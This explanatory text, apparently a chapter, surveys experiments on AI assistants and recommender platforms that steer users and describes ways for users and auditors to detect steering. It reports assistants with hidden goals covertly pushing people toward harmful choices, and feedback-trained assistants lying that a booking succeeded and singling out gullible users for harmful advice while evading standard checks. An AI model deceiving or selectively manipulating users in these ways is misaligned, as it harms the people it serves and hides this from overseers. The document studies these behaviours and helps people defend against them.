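An agent can influence people in more ways through conversation than through rewards or trivia answers. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

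The neutral assistant had instructions to help. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal that gave it 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. None of the three learned from one participant to the next.

| Assistant | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the good option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the good option |
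|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful moves on purchases, 62.3 per cent with the manipulative assistant and 35.8 per cent with the neutral one. By those figures, the gap would still be large, at about 27 points instead of 33.

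The list of tactics made no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. It may have made the manipulation easier to spot, since 28.9 per cent of shoppers whose assistant had the list mentioned ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose manipulative assistant did not. Most participants still called both assistants helpful.

Participants chose for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose, so the percentages may not carry over to real spending. Because all three assistants received the participant's personality scores, Sabour and colleagues can't show whether knowing someone's personality helped an assistant manipulate them.

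A much larger project at Google DeepMind put small sums of money at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency with half of these participants, and not to deceive the other half.

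Since the cards were one-sided too, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to biased information. Conversation added most in the investment studies, where both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake a bonus on their choice. On public policy, the model changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. It did worst on health, where the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already leaned towards.

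In the policy studies, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. Its effects were similar on most measures with or without those instructions. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, but may not have caused them. A user who watches for pressure and scare stories could therefore miss much of the influence. The results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one population don't reliably predict results in another.

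*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked to an AI or human persuader without being told which. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI, to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with a machine. The AI persuaders were more persuasive than the human ones. However, the human persuaders could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept out AI-written messages but also took away time people would normally use to compose an answer.

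### Steering a real choice of book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the conversation experiment closest to ordinary shopping. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a title from a real Kindle catalogue, then let them keep the book or take a dollar instead. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that ranked those books higher, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

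| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20 per cent. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, so nearly all the effect came from what the model wrote about the books. The five models did about equally well.

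Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the model had promoted, and their detection score is the share they got right. Those who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted. Instructing the model to conceal its persuasion roughly halved both the detection score and the model's gain over chance, which fell from about 41 points to 21. Concealment may therefore reduce an agent's influence.

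The warning and the labels lowered the share of readers choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though a small real benefit remains possible. This is only weak evidence against the idea that understanding an agent protects the user, because Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random. The labels therefore gave no information about quality, and readers had no strong reason to avoid a book that appealed to them.

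For the same reason, the experiment is better evidence of covert steering than of harm. People who had used a persuasive model initially kept their book about as often as everyone else. After they learned what had happened, the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Some of them evidently felt misled, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. Customers could react differently if a shop promoted its worst or most overpriced products.

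### Assistants that learn whom to mislead

In the conversation experiments described so far, the assistant got its hidden goal from an instruction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how manipulation could arise from training alone. A language model simulated each user and gave the assistant's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the assistant more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the others, and the cycle repeated.

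Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. For instance, users disliked being told that a booking tool had failed, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users gullible enough to approve when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gullible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encourage their harmful habits and give everyone else appropriate advice.

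An invented example shows why average figures would hardly reveal this. Suppose sensible advice wins approval from 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of gullible ones, while encouragement wins approval from 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of gullible ones. If 2 per cent of users are gullible, giving everyone sensible advice produces an average approval of 78.8 per cent. Encouraging the gullible users and giving everyone else sensible advice raises it to 80.2 per cent. The owner would see only a slight improvement, and 98 per cent of users would see nothing wrong because they would still get sensible advice.

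Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Mixing in large amounts of safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but the booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to notice than a lie about a ticket.

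Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with real users, which would have been costly and, in settings such as drug use, ethically difficult. They argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of people rewarded harmful replies. They also cite a study in which training models on human raters' judgements led the models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

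Later studies extended the method but still used simulated users. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to change the beliefs of another model. It also became more persuasive towards two models that weren't used in its training, so what it learned was not specific to one model. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), Zeng and colleagues trained a system to persuade simulated users to donate. It did better when it updated its estimate of the user's personality at every turn. Adding a reward for preventing changes of mind reduced the number of users who agreed to donate and then backed out.

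### What the agent had to know about each person

A user who clears her history or hides her profile assumes that an agent needs information about her in particular to steer her. The experiments differ a good deal in how far they test that assumption.

| Experiment | Setting | What the agent had on the individual | Did the design isolate its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice and trust games | Laboratory game | Moves so far | No |
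| Dezfouli and colleagues, self-control game | Laboratory game | Nothing | Yes, the effect occurred without it |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Team quiz | The team's record | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Conversation, imaginary choices | Personality scores and the chat | No, all assistants had both |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversation, small sums | The chat | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Conversation, real book | The chat | No |
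| Williams and colleagues | Conversation, simulated users | A background description | Yes, replies depended on it |

The self-control game shows that an agent can steer people using only knowledge of people in general. The adversary used a tendency that most players shared, so players could not have hidden it by keeping their own information private. Only simulations show an agent picking out particular people and treating them worse. A cleaner test of the choice game would have given the same adversary a stranger's moves instead of the player's own. If it had still drawn players to the target 70 per cent of the time, their individual records would have added nothing.

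Research on persuasive messages is also divided. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. The studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. On present evidence, hiding personal details could protect someone from being targeted individually, but it would probably offer little protection against a fluent argument that persuades most people.

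None of the experiments in the table took place on a live commercial platform. Salvi and colleagues report that large companies are already trying out sponsored content in AI conversations, and cite estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers use generative AI to research products. Williams and colleagues note that some providers already retrain models on feedback from real users. These facts show that companies have the opportunity to steer users, but not how large the effect is in daily use.

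The effect on a real platform could be larger than in these experiments, because a platform can learn from millions of people over many visits. It could also be smaller, because the experiments took away much of what a user can normally do. Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window, since they might otherwise have discovered that the charities in the study were invented. On a real site, people can check a claim elsewhere or leave. In the platform game described in the first section, only the option to leave limited how hard the platform could push users.

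## How to tell whether an agent is steering you and what it assumes

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a user of a live service doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve. She can't rely on noticing that it is steering her, since most people who talked to the persuasive assistant in the book experiment noticed no bias. A platform's explanations can also mislead. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertisements, cites research in which many of TikTok's stated reasons for recommending a video did not fit what the test account had done. Some referred to comments the account had never made, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). A user can learn more by running small experiments of her own.

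### Testing whether the agent reacts

The user needs two accounts with similar histories. She keeps using one as before and changes one kind of response on the other, then compares what the agent shows to each. Keeping everything else the same is difficult because people give feedback without meaning to. The interviews in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified six explicit kinds of feedback, nine implicit kinds people used on purpose, and 13 kinds they gave unintentionally.

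In the platform game, suppose the platform pushes on 80 per cent of visits and the user wonders whether leaving more often would lower that rate. She leaves on half her visits with the test account and always stays with the untouched one. After a while she stays on both and counts the pushes, which she can see only when she stays. The number of counting visits she needs on each account is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

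where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the push rates she wants to tell apart. Setting *z*₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent (the significance level), and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the power). Then (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is about 7.85.

- To separate 0.8 from 0.5, she needs 7.85 × 0.41 / 0.09, or about 36 visits per account.
- To separate 0.8 from 0.7, she needs 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

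With one visit a day, she could detect the large reaction in just over a month, but the small one would take more than nine months.

The formula assumes that visits are independent and that each push rate stays fixed while she counts. A learning agent violates both assumptions, because it learns from every counting visit that the test account has started staying again. She can reduce the problem by using several pairs of accounts, for example four pairs with nine counting visits on each account. At a push rate of 0.8, she loses nothing by running the experiment, because staying and leaving both give her 0.2 on average. At lower rates, she loses something each time she leaves.

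Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, built much better pairs on TikTok by cloning accounts. They replayed one account's network traffic to give other accounts the same viewing history, and checked that TikTok treated the clones alike. Some clones then skipped every video, while others pressed "Not Interested" on videos about a chosen topic. For comparison, the researchers also ran a clone of an account that had never shown any interest and a brand-new account. Each account was shown 200 videos. Both skipping and pressing the button led the agent to show fewer videos on the topic.

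### Finding out which assumptions it makes

Once the user knows that the agent reacts, she can test the five assumptions by varying the order, cost and consistency of her responses.

A user can test whether the agent treats her behaviour as stable by giving it the same responses from two accounts in opposite orders. One account stays ten times and then leaves ten times, and the other does the reverse. An agent that uses the long-run average will estimate a 50 per cent chance of staying for both. An agent that starts from 50 per cent and gives each new response a fifth of the weight will estimate about 10 per cent for the account that has just been leaving and about 90 per cent for the other. If the two accounts see very different things afterwards, the agent is following recent behaviour.

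The TikTok audit shows how easy such a test is to misread. After the period of disinterest, some accounts began watching the topic again, and it came to dominate many of their feeds. An agent that follows recent behaviour and one that kept a record of the original interest would both produce this result. Comparing these accounts with a new one that started watching the topic at the same time would help separate the two explanations. If the topic took over the new account's feed just as quickly, the old record probably didn't matter.

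Contradictory answers reveal whether the agent can recognise that it has misunderstood someone. The platform modelled by Cen and colleagues has a fixed list of user types and a probability for each. After every response it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that such a user would have responded that way, and rescales the results. Suppose it has two types, a patient user who stays 90 per cent of the time and an impatient one who stays 30 per cent of the time. A real user alternates between staying and leaving. Each pair of responses multiplies the odds that she is patient by

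(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43.

After ten pairs, the platform calculates odds of about 4,800 to 1 that she is impatient, although she fits neither type. In a live test, an agent like this would settle into treating her the same way despite the contradictions. An agent that allowed for error might keep trying different things or go back to what it shows new users.

The assumptions that users are myopic and that they answer truthfully are harder to test separately, because both lead the agent to treat a refusal as sincere. Comparing refusals that require a sacrifice with refusals that don't gives some evidence. An agent that allows for pretence should give little weight to the press of a button, and more to a user giving up something she enjoys. In the TikTok audit, some accounts watched videos on a topic and then pressed "Not Interested", while others skipped those videos. The topic usually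 declined more in the feeds of the accounts that pressed the button. TikTok's agent evidently gives considerable weight to a statement that requires no sacrifice, even when the user's behaviour contradicts it.

To find out whether the agent relies on data from similar users, a user can open two new accounts that differ only in one detail, such as age or location. Any consistent difference between their first recommendations must come from other people's data or from a rule about that group. An earlier TikTok audit cited by Mosnar and colleagues found that age had the largest effect of the demographic details it tested. To test whether the agent assumes that users act alone, a group of users would have to give the same false response from several accounts while someone watched for changes on a similar account that had not taken part.

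### Telling steering from accurate prediction

Suppose a shop recommends a kettle and the user buys it. The shop may have predicted a purchase she was about to make, or persuaded her to make one. To tell which, she needs to know what she would have done if the shop had shown her something else. Randomly changing what she sees can provide evidence of this, because the changes don't depend on what she already wanted.

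A user can run her own randomised test by tossing a coin each morning. On heads she uses the recommendations, and on tails she sticks to a list she wrote beforehand. If she spends about the same on both kinds of day, the recommendations mostly match what she would have bought anyway. If she spends more on heads days, they are changing her behaviour. But if months of recommendations have already changed her tastes, her list will reflect that too, and the test will understate the steering.

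Judging whether the influence is harmful requires a standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A user can also ask herself these questions and write down the answers. This still involves a value judgement, but the user makes it herself.

Another sign of steering is an action that lowers the agent's reward now and raises it later only if the user changes. The simulated news recommender described earlier did this by showing partisan readers articles they disliked. An agent that is only exploring should show fewer such items once it has learned that users dislike them. Exploration is a poor explanation if the agent keeps showing them to accounts whose clicks later increase and stops showing them to accounts whose clicks stay the same.

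### What outside auditors can do

Some of these tests need more accounts or data than one person has. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) lists the main ways to audit a system from outside: reading its code where that is public, surveying users, sending it repeated queries, running automated test accounts, and hiring people to use it. Test accounts, often called sock puppets, let an auditor control every action, but they behave less like real people. Data donated by users records natural behaviour but doesn't let the auditor vary one thing at a time. One study cited by Mosnar and colleagues used both test accounts and donated data, and estimated that TikTok personalised only 30 to 50 per cent of the videos it showed.

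Some platforms offer researchers public interfaces that show what content is on the platform, but not how the agent chooses it. With access to the model, an auditor could enter two user histories that differ by one click and compare the results. Carroll and colleagues observe that platforms have little reason to allow this, because evidence of manipulation would damage them. When they wrote in 2023, even Twitter had published only parts of its recommendation code and had withheld the trained model's weights, which an auditor would need most.

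The method needs some changes for AI assistants. Their replies vary even when the user's details stay the same, so an auditor has to ask each question many times and compare how often a product or claim comes up. Averages over ordinary accounts can also miss an assistant that misleads only a few people, like the simulated therapy assistant described earlier. If 2 per cent of users are gullible, an auditor would need 149 randomly chosen accounts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such user. An auditor can work more efficiently by writing pairs of user descriptions that differ only in signs of gullibility and asking for the same advice with each.

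### Measuring the power to steer

An auditor may also want to know how much a platform could steer its users, whether or not it is doing so. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power*. Let *z*(*u*) describe what user *u* does now, and *z*ᶠ(*u*) what the same user would do if the firm took action *f*. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

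*P* = max over *f* of the average over users of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))],

where dist measures how far apart the two behaviours are and E averages over chance. The auditor chooses the behaviour, the distance and the list of actions, and doesn't need to know the firm's goal or define its market.

A firm's power over its users, *P*, limits how much it can gain by steering them. If a firm trains its model on past data and ignores its own influence on users, its prediction error will be at most 4*LP* higher than the lowest it could reach by accounting for that influence, where *L* measures how sharply the error changes with users' behaviour. A firm with little power therefore has little reason to steer. In a theoretical model where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from the firm, its power shrinks as the alternatives to its service improve, and reaches zero when an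 alternative is just as good.

The platform's measured power depends heavily on which behaviour the auditor chooses. In the platform game, the user stays at every push rate up to 0.8. If the auditor measures only whether she stays, the platform has zero power over that whole range, even though her payoff falls from 1 to 0.2. If the auditor measures her payoff instead, the platform's power starting from a push rate of zero is 0.8. Hardt and colleagues make a related distinction between power and harm, and treat high power as a reason to investigate further.

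An auditor can find a lower limit on power by measuring the effect of a single action, such as swapping the first two items on a page. The paper applies this to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per display, or 21 per cent of the second slot's average. This result applies to the search engine's power over all its users only if what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks.

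In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the effect directly, without the search engines' cooperation. Their browser extension, Powermeter, randomly rearranged results before the page became visible. It delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds and added nothing to it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study was most likely to affect behaviour, and kept the arrangement the same when someone repeated a search.

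| Change on Google | Effect on clicks for the top ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Fell from 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Moved down two places | Fell by 27 percentage points, more than half |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes above | Fell by 66% |

The last row compares pages with and without those extras, using only searches where Google showed a shopping box. These searches made up 3.2 per cent of the data, so the estimate is less certain than the others.

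The experiment also found signs of both steering and prediction. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so click records would have appeared to confirm any of the rankings tested. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top place than other results did when the extension put them there, which suggests Google had also identified what people wanted.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not represent all users. Still, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved two places. The extension made only small changes, and a search engine could probably shift more clicks with larger ones. Auditors may struggle to test larger changes because people notice when results get worse, which is why the Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after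 a week.

### Whether "not interested" buttons work

Platforms offer buttons that are supposed to let users correct the agent. Two studies of such buttons came to very different conclusions. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested them in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on a topic such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then tried 40 times to remove the topic, using a single method. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested similar buttons in a randomised experiment with volunteers from among 22,722 people who had installed its browser extension.

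| Control | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic on the homepage | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Delete from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 45% | 12% |

Part of the gap probably arose because Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube after pressing the button and may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected. The automated accounts concentrated on one topic and, in most of the tests, watched nothing more. The studies also counted different things. Liu and colleagues looked for a topic among the top ten recommendations, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one. Persistent use can therefore achieve the 88 per cent under good conditions, but most people probably get something closer to Mozilla's 11 per cent.

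None of the methods significantly reduced the topic among the suggestions that YouTube shows beside a video. In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent did not know that the best button, "Not interested", existed. TikTok puts its version in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. The 2026 audit found that it usually worked better than skipping, but the effect often didn't last once an account started watching the topic again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting.

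### Errors that spoil a test

The most common error is collecting too few independent observations, even with a lot of data. Videos in one feed resemble one another, so 200 videos from one account give an auditor less information than one video from each of 200 accounts. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per account and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same account. With a correlation of only 0.05, 200 videos from one account are worth about 18 independent ones. This is why Kaplan and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times for each topic.

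Trying many comparisons makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one difference that isn't real. Mosnar and colleagues found that changing the measure could lead to completely different conclusions, so a tester should choose the measure before looking at the results.

Contamination occurs when something other than the planned change reaches the agent. Two accounts on one phone may share an advertising identifier, and two in one household share an internet address. Liu and colleagues gave every automated account its own address in the same region, and the TikTok researchers reset the app's data and the advertising identifier before each experiment. An action can also fail to reach the agent. Mosnar and colleagues requested their test accounts' records under European data protection law and found that TikTok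 might not have counted some of the likes and follows. The follow button on the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary users. A tester who sees no reaction should check her account's records before concluding that the agent doesn't respond to the action.

The agent can also change during a test, for instance because its owner retrains it or because it is exploring. Running the untouched account at the same time as the test account helps separate these changes from the effect of the user's behaviour. If the push rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on the test account and from 0.8 to 0.7 on the untouched one, the user's behaviour explains a fall of only 0.1. In the YouTube study, the accounts that did nothing to remove their topic were shown about a third more of it by the end, though the change was not statistically significant.

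Even a sound audit result can go out of date. An earlier TikTok audit found that following an account influenced the feed most, but when Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work more than three years later, watching had the strongest effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because some of their tests gave consistent results when they reran them soon afterwards. Changes in TikTok, its content or the audit method could all have contributed. The researchers needed about nine person-months to establish this much.

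## Acting as a different kind of user

An agent that assumes its users answer truthfully will learn false preferences as readily as real ones. A user who knows this can pick preferences that would get her better treatment and respond as if they were her own. Game theorists call this pretence follower deception, or manipulation of the leader. Here the user is the follower and the agent is the leader.

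### Pretence in the platform game

In the platform game, leaving is worth 0.2 to the user, and a platform that has learned this pushes its own product on 80 per cent of visits. If she behaves as though leaving were worth 0.9, she stays only when the platform pushes on 10 per cent of visits or fewer, so the platform does best by pushing on exactly 10 per cent. It then earns 0.1 instead of 0.8, and she earns 0.9 instead of 0.2. From then on she loses nothing by keeping up the act, because at that rate she really does prefer to stay.

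A user who pretends does worse while the platform is still learning. Suppose the platform searches by bisection. It starts at a push rate of 0.5, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining range, going up if the user stayed and down if she left. The table compares an honest user with two pretenders, all of whom value leaving at 0.2.

| Round | Honest | Acts as if leaving were worth 0.6 | Acts as if leaving were worth 0.9 |
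|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rate 0.5, stays, earns 0.50 | rate 0.5, leaves, earns 0.20 | rate 0.5, leaves, earns 0.20 |
| 2 | rate 0.75, stays, earns 0.25 | rate 0.25, stays, earns 0.75 | rate 0.25, leaves, earns 0.20 |
| 3 | rate 0.875, leaves, earns 0.20 | rate 0.375, stays, earns 0.63 | rate 0.125, leaves, earns 0.20 |
| 4 | rate 0.813, leaves, earns 0.20 | rate 0.438, leaves, earns 0.20 | rate 0.063, stays, earns 0.94 |
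| 5 | rate 0.781, stays, earns 0.22 | rate 0.406, leaves, earns 0.20 | rate 0.094, stays, earns 0.91 |
| Total | 1.37 | 1.98 | 2.44 |

The user who acts as if leaving were worth 0.9 has a lower total than the honest user for the first three rounds, by up to 0.35, and a higher total from the fourth. The user who exaggerates less is ahead of the honest user from the second round and has the highest total of the three until the fifth. Someone who expects to visit only a few times should therefore exaggerate less. If the platform stops searching after five rounds and keeps to the highest rate each user accepted, the honest user will earn 0.22 on every later visit, the mild exaggerator 0.63, and the strong exaggerator 0.91.

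The timing of the pretence matters a great deal, because once a user stays at 0.5, a bisecting platform sets 0.5 as the lower bound on her limit and never tries anything lower. If an honest user started pretending in round 5, the platform would already be searching between 0.75 and 0.813, and she could get at most 0.25 a visit. To do better she would need a new account or an agent that discards old behaviour, which is one reason to run the test for recency described earlier.

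Refusing also gets harder as the offers improve. The bolder pretender gives up 0.3 by leaving in the first round, 0.55 in the second and 0.675 in the third, just before the platform makes an offer she can accept. Accepting a rate of 0.125 would do little harm if she refused every higher rate afterwards, since she would still end up with about 0.875 a visit.

The calculation makes pretence look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes the user sees each push rate before she chooses. On a real site she would have to estimate the rate from her visits. Telling a rate of 0.8 from 0.5 took about 36 visits in the earlier example, so three rounds of refusal could last for months.

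### Which outcomes a user can bring about

Birmpas and colleagues worked out how far pretence can go. In their model the agent knows its own payoffs, learns about the user only from what she does or claims to want, and commits to the strategy that is best against what it has learned. An outcome consists of a strategy *x* for the agent and a response *j* from the user. Write *u*(*x*, *j*) for the agent's payoff and *M* for its maximin payoff,

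*M* = max over *y* of min over ℓ of *u*(*y*, ℓ),

where *y* runs over the agent's strategies and ℓ over the user's responses. If the agent learns only from responses, the user can bring about the outcome exactly when *u*(*x*, *j*) is at least *M*.

The proof has two cases. If an outcome gives the agent less than *M*, the user cannot keep the agent there, because it can switch to its maximin strategy and get at least *M* whatever she does. If the outcome gives the agent *M* or more, she can respond to *x* with *j* and to every other strategy with the response that minimizes the agent's payoff. The agent then gets at most *M* from any other strategy, so it can do no better than *x*.

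In the platform game, *M* is zero, so the user can bring about any outcome, including one where the platform never pushes and she earns 1.

She can end up worse off if she acts as though leaving were worth too much. Suppose we change the game slightly so that an advertiser pays the platform 0.3 for every push, even if the user leaves. The platform can then guarantee itself 0.3 by always pushing. If she acts as though leaving were worth 0.9, the platform can earn at most 0.1 by keeping her, so it pushes every time and she gets 0.2. If she acts as though leaving were worth 0.69, the platform can earn 0.31 by keeping her, slightly more than 0.3, so it keeps her and she gets 0.69.

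In the proof, the user brings about a push rate of 0.1 by staying at exactly that rate and threatening to leave at every other, including 0.05. No user with fixed payoffs would behave that way, and an agent that checked might notice, so Birmpas and colleagues add a consistency condition. For each response, the strategies that draw it must form a closed convex polytope (a region with flat sides and no dents), and these regions must cover all the agent's strategies and overlap only at their borders. A user who gives the same response to two strategies must therefore also give it to any mixture of them. In the platform game, she can meet the condition by staying at every rate up to 0.1 and leaving at every rate above it.

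When both sides have three or more actions, responses can meet this condition without fitting any set of payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the user can still use responses that do fit some payoffs to reach every outcome that passes the maximin test. They also show how to compute these payoffs in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a power of the size of the game. For each of her responses, a computer finds the agent's strategy that is best for her while still giving the agent at least *M*. She picks the best of these outcomes and constructs payoffs that lead to it.

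In the simpler cases, the false payoff for each response other than *j* is the agent's own payoff with the sign reversed. The false payoff for *j* against a strategy *y* is

−*u*(*y*, *k*) + α[*u*(*x*, *j*) − *u*(*y*, *j*)],

where *k* is the other response that would hurt the agent most at *x*, and α is a positive number. In the platform game, take staying at a push rate of 0.1 as the target and set α to 1. The platform earns nothing when the user leaves, so leaving gets a false payoff of 0 and staying gets 0.1 − *y*. Adding 0.9 to both changes no decision and gives 0.9 for leaving and 1 − *y* for staying. This is exactly the user who values leaving at 0.9.

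The false preferences are thus built around opposing the agent's interests. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result that, in games about guarding targets and under mild assumptions, the follower always does best by pretending to be the leader's exact opponent. The leader then gets only its maximin payoff.

Ties between push rates can also cause a problem. If the user in the original platform game acts as though leaving were worth 1, she will accept only a push rate of zero. The platform then earns nothing whichever rate it chooses, so it has no reason to choose zero. She can fix this by asking for slightly less. If she acts as though leaving were worth 0.99, the platform earns 0.01 at a push rate of 0.01 and less at every other rate, so 0.01 is its single best choice and she gets 0.99.

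Birmpas and colleagues prove that such a remedy always exists, at an arbitrarily small loss, if the agent has a single best action against each of the user's responses. The platform game fails this condition, because the platform earns nothing from either action when the user leaves, but the remedy still works there. They also construct a game without a remedy. The user benefits from only one of her two responses, the agent earns the same from all its actions when she gives that response, and it always earns more when she gives the other. She can't make the agent prefer the action she wants, so the most she can guarantee herself falls from 1 to 0. Exact ties like this would almost never arise by chance, and Birmpas and colleagues write in the journal version that a follower can induce "almost any" outcome that passes the maximin test.

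### Imitating someone on the agent's list

Some agents sort people into a fixed list of types, like the platform in the earlier example that recognised only patient and impatient users. A user can then only imitate types on that list. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher loses 1 if the ranger is there. Otherwise, a type A poacher gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 in either.

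Against an honest type A poacher, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with a payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger does best by dividing its time equally. A type A poacher who pretends to be type B faces a patrol in area 1 only half the time, and earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. The ranger's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, unless it has designed its policy to account for pretence.

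A type A poacher posing as type B must keep up the act when the ranger tests it by spending 60 per cent of its time in area 1. An honest type A would attack area 1 and earn 0.6, but a type B would attack area 2, so the poacher must attack area 2 as well and lose 0.2. Each such test leaves him 0.8 worse off, so he needs to benefit from the lighter patrol often enough to make up for it.

Type B gains nothing by imitating type A. Imitating another type helps only users whom the agent would treat worse if it identified their real type. A shopper who would pay a high price has reason to act like a thrifty one, but not the other way round.

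A user's pretence doesn't always hurt the agent. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the leader would normally defect, leaving both players with −2. If the follower convincingly pretends to like mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates and both get −1. This works if the leader has to choose a single action. A leader that could randomize between the two would cooperate only half the time, which is enough to keep a follower with the pretended tastes cooperating, and the pretender would get −2 again.

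### What the user has to know

To choose her threats, the user must know which of her responses hurt the agent. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) shows how much this knowledge helps her, using an example in which the agent picks one of two actions and the user sees the choice before responding.

| | User responds with 1 | User responds with 2 |
|---|---|---|
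| Agent takes action 1 | agent 0.3, user 0.1 | agent 0.1, user 0.05 |
| Agent takes action 2 | agent 0.2, user 1 | agent 0.3, user 0.1 |

An honest user always gives response 1. The agent then earns 0.3 from action 1 and 0.2 from action 2, so it settles on action 1 and she gets 0.1. If she instead gives response 2 whenever the agent takes action 1, the agent earns only 0.1 from that action, so it switches to action 2 and she gets 1. While the agent is learning, she gets 0.05 less than she would by responding honestly each time it tries action 1.

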